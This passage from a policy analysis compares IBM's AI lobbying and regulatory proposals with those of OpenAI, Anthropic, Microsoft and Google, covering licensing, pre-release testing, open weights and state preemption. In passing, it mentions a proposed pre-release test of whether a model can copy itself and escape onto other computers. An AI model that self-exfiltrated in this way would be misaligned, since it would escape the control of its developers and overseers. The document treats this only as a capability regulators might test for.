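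Organizations that lobbied on AI in 2023 spent $957 million on federal lobbying that year, according to OpenSecrets, but that total covers every subject they lobbied on, not just AI.

Counting lobbyists avoids the problem of dividing up the money. For *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen searched five years of filings for AI and related subjects, such as facial recognition and self-driving cars. It counted 3,410 lobbyists in 2023, up 120 percent from 1,552 in 2022. Microsoft had 60 and Amazon 35. IBM was not among the top ten clients, so it had at most 29, the number for tenth-place Verizon.

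These counts have weaknesses. The 3,410 figure counts a person who lobbied for two clients twice; the number of individuals was 2,136. Someone who raised AI once counts as much as someone who worked on nothing else. The counts also depend on the search terms. Public Citizen found 566 organizations lobbying on AI in 2023, whereas OpenSecrets, which searched only for "AI" and "artificial intelligence", found about 460.

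The number of lobbyists has continued to rise. *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026) reported that Public Citizen counted 3,570 for 2025, or 26 percent of all federal lobbyists. Because that percentage is a share of registered lobbyists, the comparable figure for 2023 is probably the count of 2,136 individuals. The comparison is still imperfect, because Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) used a slightly different method and included lobbying on data centers.

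### Trade associations and other channels

IBM's lobbying reach through trade associations was much wider than its own reports suggest. According to Chevedden, IBM belonged to the US Chamber of Commerce, the Business Roundtable and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI). All three were among the six clients with the most AI lobbyists in Public Citizen's count for 2023. The Chamber came first with 81, the Business Roundtable had 42 and ITI had 33.

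The Chamber reported spending $19.08 million on lobbying in the last quarter of 2023 (U.S. Senate, 2024), more than three times what IBM spent in all of 2024. But the Chamber lobbies for many members on almost every issue that concerns business. IBM's share of that effort is unknown, and an association's position on AI may be a compromise that IBM would not have chosen.

There is at least some evidence that IBM and BSA, the software association, had ideas in common. In March 2023, two months before Montgomery's hearing, IBM's Scott Crowder testified to a House subcommittee, mainly about quantum computing, and recommended best practices against AI bias "similar to BSA's framework published in 2021" (Crowder, 2023).

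Under a long-standing policy, IBM does not contribute to political parties or candidates, either directly or through trade associations. It also has no political action committee, the usual vehicle for corporate donations to campaigns. Campaign finance records are therefore of little help in tracing its influence. The policy does allow IBM to pay intermediaries that advocate for it on public policy.

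The totals include some less conventional lobbying. At least once a year, IBM invites executives from around the country to Washington for two days of briefings and meetings with their members of Congress. The company says it tracks the time and expenses of staff who do grassroots lobbying and includes them in its quarterly reports. Publishing papers like the 2020 proposal is different because a paper addressed to the public is not by itself a lobbying contact.

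### The stockholder proposal

Chevedden proposed that IBM publish an annual report on its lobbying, including its payments for direct, indirect and grassroots lobbying, who received them and how the board oversaw them. The proposal won 48.1 percent of the vote in 2023 and 33.7 percent in 2024. Chevedden urged stockholders to support it again in 2025.

IBM opposed the proposal. According to Chevedden, the company replied that it "already provides the disclosure requested" and pointed to its high ranking for political transparency. Chevedden objected that the ranking concerns political contributions, not lobbying, and that IBM does not reveal what it pays trade associations or how much of that money goes to lobbying. Several other companies, including Microsoft and Intel, disclose this.

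IBM's reply to Chevedden was partly right. The company publishes its yearly federal lobbying total, lists its trade association memberships and gives a range for its spending on lobbying the European Union, most recently €1.75 million to €2 million. But IBM was wrong to claim that this met the whole request, because stockholders could not see its payments to the associations. Chevedden did not ask for spending by issue or for IBM's position on each bill, so the report he wanted could have shown how much IBM paid the Chamber or BSA without showing how much of its lobbying concerned AI.

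## How IBM's positions differed from those of the frontier labs

The frontier labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, build the most capable general-purpose models, and they also lobbied Congress. Testimony and written answers, unlike lobbying totals, can show how their requests differed from IBM's. The sharpest contrast came in May 2023, when Altman, testifying beside Montgomery, asked for rules on powerful models themselves.

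### Altman's licensing plan

Altman answered Kennedy's request for specific reforms with three proposals, according to the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee transcript. He would create an agency that licenses any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the licence away. He would set safety standards for dangerous capabilities, with tests that a model must pass before release. One test might check whether a model can copy itself and escape onto other computers. He would also require audits by experts from outside both the company and the agency.

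When Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked which models the law should cover, Altman said the easiest approach was to set a threshold for compute, the amount of computation that goes into a model. The threshold would have to change over time, and might fall as developers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, and suggested covering models that can manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. Abilities are closer to the actual danger, but a developer can't test them until some version of the model exists. Before training starts, it does know roughly how much compute it will use. Because Altman wanted licences for development as well as release, he would probably have needed both measures.

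Altman meant his licensing plan for future models rather than those of the day. He told Hirono that it was for the approach to artificial general intelligence, a much more powerful technology that he thought might take a long time to arrive. In his written answers of 22 June, *Questions for the Record*, Altman (2023) supported licensing for "future generations of the most highly capable foundation models". Under this plan, OpenAI could presumably have gone on selling GPT-4 without a licence, although WIRED gave GPT-4 as an example of a model that would need one under the Blumenthal–Hawley framework.

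Altman also asked for less in writing than in his reply to Kennedy. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), he asked for "licensing or registration requirements". With registration alone, the government would know about a model but could not refuse it permission. In the June answers he wrote that licensees "could be required" to assess risks before release, but he did not repeat that their models would have to pass.

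Kennedy had asked which tests a model must pass before release. Altman replied that OpenAI sometimes sets numerical targets, such as how often a model refuses requests in a risky category, and at other times relies on a broader judgement that its understanding of the risks has settled. An agency would have trouble making that kind of judgement a condition of a licence.

### One model under both plans

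Suppose a developer trains a model well beyond GPT-4 that can help someone design a new virus. A bank wants to rent the model to screen loan applications.

Altman's plan places most of the obligations on the developer, which needs a licence, has to test for dangerous capabilities and must let outside experts check the results. If the model fails the biology test, the developer cannot release it until the problem is fixed. The bank can then use the model without a licence of its own. It still has to obey lending law, and under the liability framework Altman had in mind, it might share the blame for any harm if it ignored the developer's rules on use.

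Under IBM's plan, a developer can release a model after disclosing information about its training data and performance. A bank that uses the model in a lending tool has to assess the tool, test it for bias and attest that it has done so. Nobody has to test whether the model helps with viruses, because neither company is deploying it for that.

If a bank that uses AI to screen applicants switches to a small, older model, the licence Altman proposed would no longer apply, even though the small model can reject the same applicants for the same bad reasons. The bank's duties under IBM's plan would not change. The two plans largely address different dangers, and Congress could have enacted both.

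At the September hearing, Microsoft's Brad Smith supported licences for high-risk uses as well as advanced models, according to the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee transcript. He wanted obligations on both developers and deployers, and pointed out that Microsoft was both. He expected a central agency to handle some matters, and other agencies and the courts to handle the rest. He also called for a safety brake, a way to stop an AI system that controls critical infrastructure such as the electrical grid. This requirement would regulate a use of AI and demand more than IBM's impact assessment.

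### Disagreements among the labs

Anthropic emphasized testing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, testified to the same subcommittee in July 2023. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he proposed that new models pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" during development and before release. He gave priority to national security, citing a six-month study Anthropic conducted with biosecurity experts. They found that existing models could fill in some of the harder steps in using biology to cause harm, though incompletely and unreliably. Amodei expected that without safeguards, models might well fill in all of them within two or three years. He only outlined the study, so the public could not check how well it supported that forecast.

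Amodei wrote that strict standards might slow AI development substantially, and that this "may be a necessary outcome". He suggested that NIST, the federal standards institute, oversee the tests. At the hearing he said he was "very agnostic" about whether to create a new agency or extend the powers of existing ones, as long as Congress moved fast, according to *Senate Hearing 118-108*.

Amodei was closer to Montgomery than to Altman on the question of an agency. But a rule that a model must pass a test before release works much like a licence, and Amodei described the best case as "basically prior restraint". He also warned that if government cannot measure the risks, its regulation will be "a rubber stamp". Altman's licences would have the same problem, since they also depended on tests that researchers were still developing.

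The position of Google, which owns Google DeepMind, was closer to IBM's. In comments to the Commerce Department in June 2023, Google said it preferred having existing regulators oversee AI, with advice from a body such as NIST, to having a single department for AI.

The companies disagreed more about whether the law should require testing than about testing itself. In July 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta were among seven companies that promised the White House they would test their models before release. IBM made a similar promise that September. Amodei wanted legislation making such tests mandatory, which IBM had not asked Congress for.

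| Issue, 2023–2024 | IBM | Frontier labs and Meta |
|---|---|---|
| New agency | Start with existing regulators | OpenAI and Microsoft in favour; Anthropic open to either; Google preferred existing regulators |
| Licensing | Qualified support in May 2023, opposed from September | OpenAI in favour for the most capable future models; Microsoft for advanced models and high-risk uses; Anthropic asked for mandatory tests |
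| Testing before release | Voluntary for models; impact assessments for high-risk uses | OpenAI and Anthropic wanted legal requirements; Google, Microsoft and Meta had made voluntary promises |
| Open release of model weights | In favour | Meta released its Llama models; OpenAI withheld its most powerful ones; Anthropic worried about larger future models |
| Liability | Mostly existing common law | OpenAI wanted developers, companies building on their models, and users to share responsibility |

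### The case for open models

Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, can run the model and modify it. In December 2023 IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and other organizations that promotes open AI development. In 2024 IBM also defended open weights in comments to the Commerce Department, which was studying whether the government should restrict such weights.

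Krishna claimed that openness has safety benefits, and it also suits a scheme that puts most duties on deployers. A bank that holds a model's weights can test the model thoroughly and keep using the same version, whereas a bank that rents access must rely much more on what the developer tells it, and the developer may change the model.

At the July hearing, Amodei gave the main argument against releasing a model's weights. A company that controls its model can monitor how people use it, cut off those who misuse it and change what the model will do, but it loses these abilities once it releases the weights. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI researcher who had supported open source throughout his career, shared the concern. As an example, Blumenthal said people had already adapted Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to produce sexual material without the consent of those depicted.

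IBM's plan would do as little to prevent this kind of misuse as it would to stop the election fraudster in Hirono's example. If anyone can prevent the harm, it is the developer, before releasing the model. But Amodei conceded that the open models already released posed relatively limited risks, and he saw room for small and medium-sized ones. He objected to much larger open models, which companies might spend hundreds of millions of dollars to train. So in 2023 he and IBM could have agreed about most of the open models then available, but they differed over whether government should act before more dangerous ones arrived.

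Altman praised the open-source community, but OpenAI shared the weights of its most powerful models only with Microsoft. Altman explained that offering models as a service lets OpenAI monitor misuse, and wrote that the company also did so "in part to protect its intellectual property".

### Who stood to gain

Krishna's complaint that licences would entrench a few powerful companies was aimed at plans like Altman's. Altman had already tried to address this concern, telling Welch that the regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies. He said startups, independent researchers and open-source projects would face lighter rules but would not be exempt, because a smaller model can also cause great harm.

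A compute threshold for licensing would protect a small developer that intends to stay small. A company trying to catch up with OpenAI would have to cross the threshold, probably with less money and fewer lawyers. If government lowered the threshold as algorithms improved, licensing would also reach developers with smaller budgets. Altman saw some benefit in having few leading companies, since government could watch them more closely, but he told Booker that there was danger in it too.

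In the labs' defence, Altman said that few companies could afford to train the most advanced models anyway. If he was right, a licence would add little to an existing barrier. He had also agreed with Graham that the agency should be able to put a company out of business, a large risk for OpenAI to accept just to keep out competitors.

IBM's plan also suited its own business. It would have required little beyond disclosure from developers of general models, including IBM. Most of the work would have fallen on banks, employers and other businesses, many of them the kind of customer IBM serves. They would have needed tools to test and document their systems, and IBM sells such tools. Montgomery brought them up herself, telling Hawley that IBM had been "out ahead" in developing technology to record what data a model was trained on and to monitor its behaviour.

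She partly answered the charge of self-interest when Senator Alex Padilla of California asked about bias. She said IBM could not just call for testing without having the technology to do it, and that it had contributed some of its toolkits to open source. IBM could also argue that regulating its customers might reduce its sales, because a bank facing a costly assessment might decide not to buy AI at all. It is hard to say how those effects would balance out, but the gain to IBM is less certain than its critics might assume.

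Each company asked for rules that it was well placed to comply with. Blumenthal told the May witnesses that many industries come to Congress to say, "we're all in favor of rules, but not those rules," though he thought these witnesses were sincere. One way to judge their sincerity is to look at what the companies asked for once the political pressure had eased.

### State laws and the shift after 2023

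Montgomery's requests in June 2023 included federal preemption, impact assessments and disclosure, so IBM was in effect proposing to trade state rules for national ones. A company that uses one hiring tool across the country has good reason to want a single set of tests. Marcus had made a related point about models in May, saying that developers might have to train separate versions at great expense if Missouri and California had different rules.

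The argument against preemption is that states may act while Congress does not. Blumenthal and Hawley, both former state attorneys general, also valued state enforcement. At the September hearing, Blumenthal spoke of their "deep and abiding affection" for the powers of state attorneys general.

In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz of Texas backed a moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected that July by 99 votes to 1. In Axios' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna on AI policy* that October, Krishna said he was sorry that it "got stomped on" and explained that IBM had long advocated federal legislation. But in 2023 IBM had proposed limiting the states in exchange for federal safeguards, and the moratorium would not have enacted the safeguards on Montgomery's list.

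Axios then asked Krishna which AI regulations the federal government should impose. He named none and said that existing laws on mail fraud, consumer abuse and consumer finance could already stop deliberate misuse. Axios condensed the interview, so he may have said more. But a biased hiring tool is rarely deliberate misuse, and Montgomery had wanted impact assessments largely to catch unintended harms. Krishna's answer fits the lighter regulation that IBM had asked for that March.

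OpenAI asked the White House in March 2025 for relief from state AI laws, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly opposed the moratorium on them that June and called for a federal transparency standard. IBM had been closer to Anthropic than to OpenAI on the need for a new agency, but on state laws it was now closer to OpenAI.

Altman also changed his emphasis. In May 2025, he told the Senate that the country needed to "keep doing the things that have worked for so long". Fortune (2025) called this testimony "worlds away" from his appearance two years earlier, when he had proposed the licensing agency. The comparison is slightly unfair, since lawmakers in 2023 had asked mainly about safety and regulation. But IBM was more consistent than OpenAI on licences after September 2023.

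IBM may have moved a little closer to the labs' 2023 position in May 2026, when Krishna accepted quick security reviews. Montgomery's four-part plan would not have made developers wait for a review.
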